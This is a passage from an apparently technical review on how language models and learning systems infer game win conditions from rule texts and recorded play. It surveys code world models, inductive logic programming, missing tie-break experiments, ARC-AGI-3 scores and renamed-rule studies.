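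Kirk and Laird came closer to extracting goals from language. Their *Interactive Task Learning for Simple Games* (2014) describes an agent that learns games and puzzles from a human teacher, who explains in restricted English which moves are legal and what the goal is. The agent asks about words it doesn't know, then builds conditions it can test on the board. It got the goal from the teacher's words, but the teacher had to use sentences it could parse and was there to clear up misunderstandings.

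Two later reading tasks, for agents that learn by trial and error, used text in a more limited way. In RTFM (2020), by Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, the agent reads which team of monsters to defeat, and a document explains which monsters belong to that team and which items work against them. In Messenger (2021), by Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan, the agent has to take a message to a recipient while avoiding an enemy, and a short manual explains which character has which role. These details change between games, so the agent can't succeed without reading. But the type of goal never changes, and the agent can learn it from rewards during training. Neither task would show whether an agent could recognise a reversed goal, such as the one in misère tic-tac-toe.

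### From a rule text to a working program

A language model can write the test for winning itself, along with the rest of the game. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro translate rule texts into code world models written in Python. Their method has four steps:

1. The agent plays five complete games with random moves and records the states, legal moves and rewards.
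2. Gemini receives the rule text and tests based on these records. It writes functions that list the legal moves, produce the state after a move, identify whose turn it is (with a special code for "the game is over"), and return each player's reward.
3. The system runs the functions and compares the results with the records. When a test fails, Gemini receives the error message and revises the code. The system keeps several versions and tends to work on those that pass many tests or have had few revisions. It stops when every test passes or after about 500 calls to Gemini.
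4. Monte Carlo tree search plays the game, using the finished program to run 1,000 simulations before each move.

For tic-tac-toe, Gemini wrote a program that lists the eight winning lines. If one of them holds three identical marks, the reward function returns 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. The function serves the same purpose as the `goal` rules in GDL.

Lehrach and colleagues tried the method on ten games. In five, players can see everything: tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, backgammon, a six-by-six tic-tac-toe with lines of four, and a small chess variant with unusual pieces. In the other five, players lack some information: Leduc poker, bargaining, gin rummy, a card game called Hand of War, and Quadranto, in which two players hunt each other on a grid, knowing only which quarter of it the other is in. The researchers created four of the games (the tic-tac-toe and chess variants, Quadranto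 and Hand of War), so Gemini could not have seen code for them.

On 10,000 moves from new games, the method's programs matched the real game every time in four of the five games without hidden information, and 99.93% of the time in the fifth, backgammon. Tic-tac-toe and Connect Four took two calls to Gemini on average, the new chess variant about five, and backgammon about seventeen. The agent also played all five games about as well as one that searched with the real rules.

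The code-based agent beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which played directly from the rules, in four of the five games. In the fifth, tic-tac-toe, nearly every match was a draw. Some of these wins reveal little about whether Gemini understood the goal. In backgammon, it forfeited all 200 matches by failing to make a legal move, and in the chess variant it forfeited 189 of 200. Large tic-tac-toe is a better comparison because none of Gemini's losses there were forfeits. The code-based agent won 89 of 100 matches moving first and 93 of 100 moving second. Gemini may still have lost because of shallow search rather than a misread goal, since only the code-based agent ran simulations.

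The method failed on gin rummy. After 500 calls, the programs passed 78% of the tests based on the recorded games and matched 75% of moves in new ones, according to the paper's results table (its text gives 84% and 79%). Lehrach and colleagues suspect the scoring phase was the cause. Players try to arrange their cards into sets and runs, and leftover cards count against them. A round ends when a player "knocks". That player then declares sets and runs one at a time, the opponent may add leftover cards to them, and both count what remains. If the knocker has 7 points left and the opponent 25, the knocker scores the difference of 18. If the knocker has 8 and the opponent 6, the opponent scores the difference of 2 plus a bonus of 25.

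The rule text for gin rummy also describes the goal in two ways, calling forming sets and runs the primary objective and minimising leftover points the ultimate goal. The win condition depends on a comparison with the opponent, so neither description is quite right. In the last example, the knocker reduced the leftover points to 8 and still lost. The 75% figure covers all kinds of moves, so it doesn't show how often the programs got the scoring wrong.

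The gin rummy agent forfeited 94% of its games against an opponent using the real rules. It still beat Gemini comfortably, because Gemini forfeited at least 99% of the games between them. A table showing only the winners would have made the worst translation of the rules in the study look like one of the best.

Gemini also wrote functions to estimate the value of unfinished positions, a task Fluxplayer handled with fuzzy logic. These improved play in only two of the ten games. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, developed the idea further by repeatedly rewriting such estimates for individual games and keeping those that led to good play. Existing game code supplies the final scores in their system, so the rules help with strategy but don't have to supply the goal, much as in the Civilization II player.

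### One sentence, more than thirty win conditions

The one-sentence rules of tic-tac-toe left a few questions open, and the rules of a game with captures leave more. In Lines of Action, two players each start with twelve pieces on a chessboard. A piece moves exactly as many squares as there are pieces on its line of movement, and it captures by landing on an enemy piece. The end rule might read: "The first player to bring all their pieces together into one connected group wins."

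The function below turns this sentence into GDL-style scores from 0 to 100. The letters mark decisions that the sentence leaves open, though most readers would consider it clear.

```python
TIE  = (50, 50)                        # A: value of a tie
LOSS = {"black": (0, 100), "white": (100, 0)}

def score(s):      # (black, white), or None while play continues
    b = connected(s, "black")
    w = connected(s, "white")
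    if b and w:
        return TIE                     # B: simultaneous wins
    if b:
        return (100, 0)
    if w:
        return (0, 100)
    if not legal_moves(s):
        return LOSS[s.to_move]         # C: no legal move
    if s.moves_made >= 200:
        return TIE                     # D: move limit
    return None
```

Simultaneous wins are possible because of captures. Suppose all of White's pieces are together except one stray, and Black also has one stray. If Black's stray captures White's and lands next to the rest of Black's pieces, both sides are connected after the same move. Each of the four gaps has at least one other sensible solution:

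| Gap in the sentence | Choice in the code | Other reasonable choices |
|---|---|---|
| A: value of a tie | Each player gets 50 | Each player gets 0 |
| B: both sides connect at once | Tie | The player who moved wins |
| C: the player to move has no legal move | That player loses | That player passes; or the game is a tie |
| D: nobody connects for a long time | Tie after 200 moves | No limit; or the player with more pieces wins |

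Combining these options gives more than thirty different win conditions, all of which fit the sentence. They give the same result in most games, but a losing player might choose different moves depending on the version. For example, the player should try to hold out until move 200 if a tie is worth 50, but would gain nothing by doing so if it's worth 0.

The order of the tests is also a decision. The code checks for a connection before it checks the move limit, so a player who connects on move 200 wins. Writing `connected` also requires deciding whether diagonal neighbours touch and whether a single piece counts as a group. If a single piece counts, a player who captures all but one of an opponent's pieces makes that opponent win.

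### Where the missing rules came from

The rule texts that Lehrach and colleagues used have gaps of the same kind. In the chess variant, a player wins by capturing the enemy general, and the text doesn't mention draws or a move limit. Yet when the code-based agent played an opponent that used the real rules, it drew 39% of its games as first player and 34% as second, so the real game had a way of ending that the text left out. The text also explains how to write a pass but not when a player may pass.

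The backgammon text includes optional rules that double or triple the value of some wins, but the researchers' version of the game counts only wins and losses. Someone reading only the text couldn't know which scoring applied.

Bargaining is the extreme case because its rule text contains no payoffs and no turn limit. In the researchers' game, two players divide a pool of items that they value differently, but the rule text is a general essay on negotiation, with advice such as being patient and opening with a strong offer. The program Gemini wrote nevertheless gives each player the total value of the items they receive, and gives both players nothing if they reach ten turns without agreeing.

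Gemini can't have extracted this goal from the text. It could have inferred the goal from the recorded games, which include the rewards, or recalled it from memory, since code for this bargaining game is on the internet. Both sources were also available for tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. A correct reward function in this study therefore shows that the whole procedure found the goal, but not that Gemini found it by reading the rules.

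*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) tested how well recorded games can make up for a missing end rule. It used the same chess variant, with a 100-move limit and an extra rule that the player with more pieces wins if both generals survive to the limit. When the text included this rule, all 20 programs that GPT-5.4-mini wrote reproduced the recorded games. When the text omitted it, the models never worked it out, even from recorded games where it applied, and Aguilar Martín concludes that they translate rules rather than infer them.

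The bargaining result seems to contradict this, but the models were different, and Gemini may have remembered the bargaining game, whereas Aguilar Martín had added his tie-break himself. He advises anyone using a translated game to complete the rule text rather than rely on examples to fill the gaps. Examples are also an unreliable check, because a program with the wrong goal can pass every sampled test if none of them reaches the ending in question.

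### Teaching the skill to a small model

Lehrach and colleagues relied on a large commercial model and, for harder games, many rounds of revision. Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, tried to train a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to write a working game at the first attempt. They collected 30 games, trained on 23 and kept seven for testing. The model first learned to imitate correct programs, then wrote its own and was rewarded when they passed automatic tests.

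The tests have four levels. The first checks that the code compiles and contains the required functions. The second runs 100 random games to find crashes and contradictions, such as an unfinished game with no legal moves. The third checks whether the program follows the rules, and the fourth deals with hidden information. A program with an inverted goal could pass every test in the first two levels, since neither compares the winner with the rule text.

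For the third level, a stronger language model read the rules of each game and wrote about five short sample games, including wins, draws at a turn limit and illegal moves. The table shows the average share of these that each model's programs handled correctly, over 25 programs per game:

| Game | Qwen before training | Qwen after training | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe variant | 17.7% | 20.6% | 80.0% |
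| Chess variant | 1.6% | 20.8% | 33.6% |
| Converge | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.0% |
| Y | 16.8% | 34.4% | 19.2% |
| Quadranto | 16.8% | 15.2% | 33.6% |
| Hand of War | 5.6% | 9.6% | 18.4% |
| Gin rummy | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 8.5% | 14.4% | 33.8% |

Training raised the overall score across all four levels from 47.3% to 53.2%, but programs earned most of their marks for compiling and running without errors. They still rarely followed the rules, and most of the improvement in rule-following came from two games, the chess variant and Y. Every model again failed at gin rummy. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, is a modest standard by now. It also had only one attempt at each program, so its scores aren't comparable with Gemini's scores after repeated revision.

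The third level mixes goals with other rules. A program could fail a sample game because it rejected a legal move or because it named the wrong winner, and the published scores don't separate these failures. Serapio and colleagues do report one error with endings, in Quadranto, where some programs from a version of the model trained only with rewards failed to detect that the game was over. They also warn that the sample games themselves may contain mistakes. If the stronger model misread an end rule, the small model would earn rewards for misreading it in the same way.

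### Translating into Ludii

In *Grammar and Gameplay-aligned RL for Game Description Generation with LLMs*, Tanaka and Simo-Serra (2025) trained an even smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to translate English rules into Ludii instead of Python. They used 410 games for training and 100 for testing.

After imitating correct descriptions, the model practised with two kinds of reward. One was the share of its output that was grammatical, counting from the beginning. The other compared the translated game with the original when both were played at random. It used five measurements:

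- how often players had a choice of moves
- how much of the board they used
- how many games ran out of time
- how similar the players' win rates were
- how many games had a winner

| Method | Compiles | Playable |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with three examples | 24.3% | 23.3% |
| Imitation only | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| Imitation and rewards | 71.3% | 70.3% |

"Playable" means that the game runs and the players can move. Tanaka and Simo-Serra don't report how many of the playable games were the intended ones, and some of their examples are missing essential rules. In Yavalath, a player wins with four in a row but loses by making three in a row first. The model trained only by imitation produced a playable Yavalath without the losing rule. This translation scored 0.012 on a scale where 0 means identical features and 1 is the score for a game that doesn't work. The fully trained model produced a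 playable version of the Knight's Tour, a puzzle in which a knight must visit every square of a chessboard once, but left out the condition for winning.

The five measurements can't detect an inverted goal in tic-tac-toe. Replacing `Win` with `Loss` in the end rule swaps the two players' win rates, which leaves the similarity between those rates and the other four measurements unchanged. Apart from random variation between samples, the misère version would receive the full reward for matching the original.

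A translated game can have the correct win condition and still be impossible to win. Tic-Tac-Mo is tic-tac-toe for three players on a three-by-five board. The fully trained model copied the win condition perfectly but sometimes gave the board only one row of five squares. Three players fill that board in five moves, so nobody places more than two marks and nobody can make a line of three. The translation counts as playable, but it would fail the old competition's requirement that each player be able to win.

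In *Boardwalk* (2025), researchers asked three large models to program 12 board games in Python rather than a special game language. The researchers replaced the names of the games and pieces so that the models would have to rely on the rules, not on code they remembered.

### Translating into game trees

A game-theory tree has payoffs at the ends of its branches but no general rule for winning. The translator has to apply the written rule to each ending and record the payoff.

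Deng, Wang and Savani (2025), in *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, used language models to produce game trees. In their method, the model first works out what each player doesn't know when making a decision, for example because another player has moved in secret. It then writes Python code that builds the tree with a standard game-theory package. If the code fails to run, the model receives the error message and can try again up to three times.

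The researchers checked each tree by hand, comparing its structure, hidden information and payoffs with the text, so their figures are more informative than a count of programs that run. They tested 18 games with five attempts at each. When GPT-4o wrote the tree directly, it got four games right at least once. With the full method, it got all 18 right at least once and 11 right every time.

One of these games is a misère version of Nim, in which players remove objects from a pile. Deng and colleagues made it by swapping the payoffs in a published version, which inverts the goal. GPT-4o failed at this game when writing the tree directly, succeeded in four of five attempts with the software package, and succeeded every time with the full method. The older GPT-4 never succeeded with any method. Deng and colleagues don't specify whether GPT-4 confused the winner and the loser or made some other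 mistake in the tree.

In *Autoformalization of Game Descriptions using Large Language Models* (2024), Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi translated a collection of mostly very small games into logic programs. Of the collection's 112 descriptions, 110 are versions of five classic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, many of them retold as everyday situations. Deng and colleagues report that Mensfelt's method translated every version of two of the classics correctly but made errors on the other three. Their own method translated all 112 descriptions correctly, 102 at the first attempt and the rest at the second. According to Deng and colleagues, a follow-up by Mensfelt's group, *Generative Agents for Multi-Agent Autoformalization of Interaction Scenarios* (2024), added an automatic test that every correct translation must pass, though some incorrect ones may pass too.

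Success on these games doesn't guarantee success on board games. The largest tree in the set of 18 has 25 decision points, and the tic-tac-toe entry has only five, far fewer than a game from an empty board would need. Half of the retellings state the payoffs as numbers, which the model only has to copy to the right place. The other half describe which outcomes each player prefers, and any numbers in the right order count as correct. More generally, Deng and colleagues say that a description defines a family of games, and that a translation is correct if it belongs to the family. The thirty-odd versions of Lines of Action form such a family, so a checker who has only the English sentence would have to accept them all, including versions the author never intended.

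### When models write both the rules and the code

By late 2026, researchers were using language models to produce collections of games for training other models. In *GameSmith* (2026), GPT-5 acts first as a designer that invents games in which players place marks on a grid, then as an engineer that programs them, with up to five attempts to pass tests that replay games. The designer must define each player's objective by who moves first rather than by the symbols on the board, because the system later changes the symbols at random. A goal such as "X wins by making a line" would be wrong if the first player's mark changed from X to another symbol.

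In *GameSmith*, the designer's text is the only statement of what the game should be, so there is no earlier rulebook to misread. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) instead uses 20 existing games from the Ludii collection. GPT-5.6-sol and Opus 4.8 wrote rule texts and code for these games, and the researchers checked each model's work against the other's. This should catch errors that only one model makes. But if both models treat a line of three as a win by default, they could produce the same wrong goal for a game in which it loses.

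## What recorded play reveals about the win condition

The rule text for bargaining contained no payoffs, but Gemini's program had the right ones, and recorded games were one possible source. Similarly, a person who watches enough tic-tac-toe can work out without a rulebook that three in a row wins. Learning a game's rules from play is the central part of inductive general game playing. It reverses the task in the general game playing competition, where programs are given the rules and have to play the game.

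### Why several goals can fit the same games

How much recorded play reveals about the win condition depends largely on whether the records include scores. Suppose a file lists every position from thousands of tic-tac-toe games between players who move at random, but no results. The file would look the same whether they were playing the ordinary or the misère version, and more games of this kind wouldn't help. If the file includes scores, a single game with a winner is enough to tell the two versions apart.

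Other differences are harder to detect. The one-sentence rules of tic-tac-toe left open whether a line completed with the ninth mark is a win or, because the board is full, a draw. Only a playthrough that ends with such a line can show which is correct, and about 22.5% of random playthroughs do. Lehrach and colleagues recorded five random playthroughs of each game, and there is a 28% chance that five random playthroughs of tic-tac-toe don't include one that ends this way.

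Aguilar Martín proves this more generally. If two sets of rules differ only in situations the records never reach, they give the same answer for every recorded move, so any measure based on those answers rates them equally. Any learner that still prefers the correct rules, however capable, must do so because of the text or its own assumptions, such as a preference for short rules.

The problem disappears when the records cover the whole game. Aguilar Martín checked a tic-tac-toe program written by a language model against the true rules, covering all 5,478 reachable positions and all 16,167 moves. He found no error that could affect play. Most games are far too large for such a check.

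### Learning the goals of 50 games from random play

In *Inductive general game playing* (2019), Cropper, Evans and Law took 50 games from the GGP competition, including checkers, Sudoku and the Prisoner's Dilemma. They recorded 1,000 random plays of each game, stopping any that reached 100 steps. Learning programs then had to learn the rules for `goal`, `terminal`, `legal` and `next` as four separate tasks, so the study measures how well they learn win conditions separately from the other rules.

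Each example has three parts: the facts B about a position, a set E⁺ of statements that are true there, and a set E⁻ of statements that are false. The learner has to find rules H that work for every example:

$$H \cup B \models e \ \text{ for every } e \in E^+, \qquad H \cup B \not\models e \ \text{ for every } e \in E^-$$

In words, the rules and the facts together must imply all the true statements and none of the false ones.

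One of the games is a solo version of Fizz Buzz. The player counts upwards, replacing multiples of three with "fizz", multiples of five with "buzz", and multiples of both with "fizzbuzz". The possible scores are 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. In one example, the player has given 20 correct answers and the score is 50. The real rule awards 50 points for 20 to 24 correct answers, but the example also fits a rule that awards 50 points for any even number of correct answers, or one that always awards 50. Only examples with other scores can rule these out.

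Cropper and colleagues tested four systems for inductive logic programming, which means learning logical rules from examples. Each system had 30 minutes per task. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true statements a system accepts and the share of false statements it rejects. They also counted the tasks a system solved perfectly, with no errors on the test data. The best system, ILASP\*, reached 86% balanced accuracy over all four kinds of task but solved only 40% of them perfectly. The results for goals and endings were as follows:

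| Method | Goal: balanced accuracy | Goal: solved perfectly | Terminal: balanced accuracy | Terminal: solved perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILASP\* | 92% | 46% | 80% | 52% |
| Metagol | 74% | 48% | 77% | 52% |
| Aleph | 83% | 32% | 60% | 16% |
| ASPAL | 52% | 4% | 59% | 18% |
| Most common answer | 82% | 32% | 53% | 12% |

Goals may not be as easy to learn as they look here next to the rules for updating the state, where ILASP\* solved only 18% of tasks perfectly. The baseline in the last row of the table ignores the position and accepts whatever was true in at least half of the training examples, yet it got the goal perfectly right in 16 of the 50 games. This is possible only if the correct answer never changed in those games' test data.

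Sudoku and Fizz Buzz are two of those 16 games. A player who fills in a Sudoku grid at random will almost certainly never solve it. In Fizz Buzz, a random player chooses from four answers each time and gets about a quarter of them right, so high scores are rare. A learner can therefore pass the test without finding out what earns a high score.

In the study's per-game results, ILASP\* learned 23 goals perfectly, but the baseline was also perfect on 11 of those games. Some of the other goals were easy for a different reason. In Rock Paper Scissors, for example, the state includes a running score, so the goal rule only has to copy it.

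Tic-tac-toe has neither shortcut. ILASP\* reached 51% balanced accuracy on the game's goal, about what it would have got by accepting every statement. The baseline reached 93% without looking at the board, because the examples came from every position in a game, not just the final one, and most positions had the same score.

Endings can also be missing from the records. In a puzzle called Untwisty Corridor, none of the training examples showed a finished game, so ILASP\* learned that the game never ends. The test data did contain an ending, and every method scored 50%.

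### Why a line is hard to learn

Goals can also be difficult because they take many conditions to define, as in Connect Four. In the competition's version, the rules for the goal consist of 14 clauses with 72 conditions and conclusions in total. They are that short only because they first define columns, rows and diagonals, then define a line in terms of these, and finally use lines to define the goal. Without such helper concepts, the same goal takes more than 400 conditions and conclusions.

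The learning systems received only basic facts, such as which disc is in which cell, so they had to invent the concept of a line or learn the rules without it. Metagol could invent concepts but had difficulty learning programs of more than eight clauses. Cropper and colleagues switched invention off in ILASP\* to keep its search manageable, and limited each rule to five conditions. When a system failed on one of the 50 games, it had usually run out of time rather than learned a wrong rule. The researchers were also unsure whether 1,000 random games always contained enough information.

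An earlier system by Łukasz Kaiser learned win conditions from video. It first converted the images into facts about the board, then searched for a logical formula that fitted them, starting with a restricted class of formulas and moving on to more expressive ones. It learned the legal moves and win conditions of tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Gomoku, Breakthrough and Pawn Whopping, but not how moves change the board. Kaiser's system had two advantages over one that watches random play. Its videos included both correct and incorrect play, and its search order let it choose between formulas that fitted equally well.

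### A tie-break that random games rarely reach

Gaps in the records matter most when the written rules omit the same information. Aguilar Martín created such a case by leaving a tie-break out of the rules for his chess variant. Under that tie-break, the player with more pieces wins if both generals survive to move 100.

Aguilar Martín had trouble finding a rule that random players would rarely trigger but that would matter to good players. He first tried six other rules, five for Connect Four and one for the chess variant. Those that strongly affected competent play all decided at least 12% of random games too, because random players reached by accident the outcomes that good players could force.

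The tie-break matters far more in competent play than in random play, because good players of the chess variant often manoeuvre until the move limit, while random players tend to lose a general early. The tie-break decided 76 of 3,000 random games, or about 2.5%. Aguilar Martín estimates that it decides about half of the games between competent players, meaning programs that use Monte Carlo tree search. That estimate looks high, since only 43% and 27.5% of such games reached the limit in two of his own measurements.

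A model's program passed the test if it exactly reproduced a sample of random games, including their results. The test could therefore catch a missing tie-break only if the sample contained a game that the tie-break had decided.

The chance that it doesn't is easy to work out. Let r be the probability that the rule decides a random game. One game fails to show the rule with probability 1 − r. The games are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and the chance that none of N games shows the rule is

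$$P(\text{missed}) = (1-r)^N$$

The tie-break has a probability r = 0.0253 of appearing in any one game. The chance of not seeing it at all is 88% in five games, about 36% in 40 games, and about 0.6% in 200 games. A tester needs 117 games for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Changing the move limit makes the rule more or less common. With 40 test games, Aguilar Martín's figures are:

| Move limit | Random games decided by the tie-break | Chance that 40 games miss it |
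|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33.7% | practically 0 |
| 60 | 10.7% | 1.1% |
| 80 | 5.6% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 35.8% |
| 120 | 1.1% | 63.4% |
| 140 | 0.7% | 76.5% |

### Passing every test and losing

To measure how much the missing rule weakens play, Aguilar Martín first used hand-written programs, so that only the tie-break could differ. Two players used the same search with 600 simulations per move, one with the true rules and the other with rules that lacked the tie-break. A referee applied the true rules, and a draw counted as half a win.

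Over 2,400 games, the player without the tie-break had a win rate of 0.404. When both players had the true rules, it was 0.495. The difference of 0.091 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.065 to 0.117, calculated from 20 separate batches of games. Across batches, the difference ranged from 0 to 0.19.

The losing player's rules were correct in at least 98% of the positions its search visited. Its only mistake was to score a game that reached the limit as a draw, when the referee gave the win to the player ahead on pieces. Its search therefore placed no value on being ahead on pieces at the limit.

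Aguilar Martín also proves a limit on this kind of damage. If two copies of a player, one with the right rules and one with the wrong rules, make the same random choices against the same opponent, they play identically until the search first applies the rules to a position where the two sets differ. The loss in average score therefore can't exceed the probability that this happens during a game. It can happen even if the position never occurs on the board, because the search also applies the rules to positions it only simulates.

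He then repeated the experiment with programs that GPT-5.4-mini wrote from the incomplete text. Nine of 20 passed every test, and in all nine cases the sample happened to contain no game decided by the tie-break. These nine had a win rate of 0.345 over 1,080 games, compared with 0.499 for players with the true rules. The gap was wider than with the hand-written program, probably because the model's code had other small faults.

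Ten of the remaining programs failed even though their samples included the tie-break. The last one failed for an unrelated reason. Programs written from the complete text had a win rate of 0.471, close to even.

The tests therefore worked whenever the sample contained the evidence. They could reject a program with the wrong win condition, but someone still had to correct the program.

### Why more examples did not restore the rule

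As a remedy, Aguilar Martín tried several ways of showing GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini games in which the tie-break applies. In one trial, he collected 54 such endings from competent play and gave each model 12 rounds of revision. Neither model added the rule, and their programs matched 95.9% of the test moves. In another, he constructed 120 positions that would not arise in real play. GPT-5.4 then broke correct parts of its program, and its accuracy fell to 0.4%.

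Each of these trials was a single run with about 40 games, so the individual win rates mean little. A larger experiment used 20 programs from each model for each sample size of 40, 120 and 200 random games. None of the 120 programs contained the rule, even though it was almost certain to turn up because the models got fresh games in every round of revision.

Aguilar Martín himself found a flaw in this experiment. The error messages were cut off after 200 characters and didn't include the expected results. The prompt also showed only the first 30 recorded moves, which can't include an ending at move 100. The tie-break was in the test data, but the models had hardly any chance to see it.

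He corrected the messages to show, for example, that one player should have received 1 and the other −1, while the program had given both 0. Twelve more runs had the same outcome. In nine of them, the model fixed everything except the tie-break.

Qwen3-Coder-30B also left the rule out in all three of its runs, and Claude Sonnet left it out in both of its runs. In one, Claude looked at the games that didn't match and concluded that a draw at the limit "already matched the specification".

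This answer suggests another reading of the results. If the shortened text gave the models grounds for treating the limit as a draw, the text conflicted with the data, and the models followed the text. That is a different failure from being unable to infer a rule, and it might even be sensible for a programmer whose instructions are supposed to be correct.

The evidence comes from one author, Aguilar Martín, who tested a few games and built the tie-break to produce this effect. The models he tested are also well behind the best of late 2026, and he leaves open whether stronger models would find the missing rule. But the formula for missed rules doesn't depend on the model, because a sample that never shows a rule gives a stronger model no more information about that rule than it gives a weaker one.

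### Finding the goal with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games launched in March 2026, gives players no written rules. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions at each step. Players are not told what the cells represent, what the actions do or what counts as success. ARC Prize (2026), the organisation behind the benchmark, says the games reward players who can set their own goals when the objective is unclear.

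The official score compares the number of actions a system needs on each level with the number people needed when they first saw the game. A system gets 100% if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline. The best verified score for a leading model was 0.51% in March and rose to 7.78% in July with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Part of the difficulty was memory, because the standard test software keeps only the notes a model writes down and discards the rest of its reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol improved when the software kept its reasoning and condensed long histories. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the standard software.

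GPT-6 Astra followed in September. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It wrote down each game's workings as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, as reported in TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the figures that ARC Prize released on 4 December. The table adds GPT-6 Astra's September scores:

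| Model | Standard software | Software that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no figure given |

Scores in different columns aren't comparable. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol had used the standard software. Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none" when the software kept its earlier work, and 62.7% at maximum effort when it didn't. A model that has worked out the goal of a game evidently scores much higher if it doesn't have to work it out again.

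Several successful systems treat the rules as something to test. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game as a program, compare its predictions with what happened, and use the program to plan. Using Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, they scored 99% on the public games, although they reran low-scoring games on the stronger model and kept the better result. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that used an openly available model without internet access. Its agents tried short series of actions and kept files of rules they had confirmed and ideas they had ruled out. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard.

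These agents succeeded where the models in Aguilar Martín's study failed, but under different conditions. Many of them were newer models, they had no text that could override the evidence, and they could choose their own experiments. The formula (1 − r)^N applies to someone who waits for a rare event to turn up in random games. A player who wonders what happens at move 100 can try to keep both generals safe until then and find out in one game.

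ARC Prize lists goal-setting as one of four abilities that the benchmark tests, along with exploration, modelling and planning. The score combines all four, so a failed level doesn't show whether the system failed to identify the goal or couldn't reach it. But a system that completes level after level in fewer actions than most people need must have inferred a goal very close to the real one, at least for the situations in those levels.

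A system that can find a goal by experimenting rather than reading can also correct a goal it has misread, provided it sees its scores. This complicates any experiment on reading, because if the system practises a game before the test, its later wins may not depend on the written rule at all.

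## How language models read rules whose names or story have been changed

A system that has practised a game or remembers it can win without relying on the written rules. The rules of tic-tac-toe, chess and Connect Four appear many times in language models' training data. A model given the rules of a familiar game may therefore rely on what it already knows, and its moves won't reveal this if the rules are the usual ones.

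Obfuscation changes a game's names or story but not its structure. It is meant to show whether a player works from the stated rules or reacts to words such as "rook". The change removes those cues, but a player who works from the rules should do as well as before.

A model's score after the names are changed doesn't prove whether it had been relying on memory. The score may fall because good names help a reader keep track of things. Most people would make more mistakes in chess if the pieces had names like "Uivv5E", even if they had never played before. A model that does rely on memory may also score as well as it did with the original names, because it can still recognise the game by its structure.

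### Scrambled names in the competitions

GGP competitions scrambled the words in their rules long before language models could play from them. Thielscher (2009), in *New Trends in General Game Playing*, shows what a program might receive in place of the rules of tic-tac-toe. The rule for the end of the game reads:

```
terminal <= brommer(een) ∨ brommer(het) ∨ ¬keer
```

The sign `<=` means "if", `∨` means "or" and `¬` means "not". The word `brommer` replaces `line`, `een` replaces `x`, `het` replaces `o`, and `keer` replaces `open`. A logic engine derives the same conclusions from this rule as from the original.

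The new words are Dutch. A brommer is a moped, and "een" and "het" mean "a" and "the". These meanings made no difference to the programs of 2009, but they could mislead a language model that has learned Dutch. In another example from Kuhlmann and colleagues, the new names could help a language model. The columns of a small chessboard, originally a, b, c and so on, become q, w, e, r and t, which is the order of the keys on a keyboard, so a model could guess the order of the columns without reading the rules that define it.

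### Thirty-five games under four sets of names

In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave language models the GDL rules without translating them into English. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two openly available models, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The 35 games are those from a pool of 86 that ranked in the top ten on at least one of five measures. The measures included how many facts a position contains and how well or badly the models had done in a trial run. The averages therefore describe a mixture of extremes rather than typical competition games.

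Each model had four tasks:

- **Next state:** give the position that results from one move in a given position.
- **Legal moves:** list every legal move in a given position.
- **Simulation:** work out the opening position from the rules, apply a given series of moves, and give the final position.
- **Free simulation:** choose a legal series of moves and give the final position.

The prompts asked for the bare answer without any explanation. The researchers scored each answer against a GDL simulator in two ways. The more forgiving score measures the overlap between the correct set of facts Y and the model's set Y′:

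$$J(Y,Y')=\frac{|Y\cap Y'|}{|Y\cup Y'|}$$

A position in tic-tac-toe consists of ten facts, one for each cell and one for whose turn it is. If a model gets one cell wrong, the two sets share nine facts and contain eleven different ones between them, so the overlap is 0.82. The stricter score is the share of answers that match completely, and this answer would count as a failure. The table gives the strict scores with the original names, using five moves for both kinds of simulation:

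| Task | Gemini Pro | Gemini Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | 0.956 | 0.836 | 0.806 | 0.313 |
| Legal moves | 0.839 | 0.691 | 0.711 | 0.141 |
| Simulation | 0.734 | 0.591 | 0.389 | 0.133 |
| Free simulation | 0.653 | 0.469 | 0.347 | 0.096 |

Świechowski and colleagues then replaced every name except GDL's keywords, in three different ways:

| Original | Placeholder | Ordinary words | Random string |
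|---|---|---|---|
| `cell` | `term12` | `openvessel` | `AoinIj6` |
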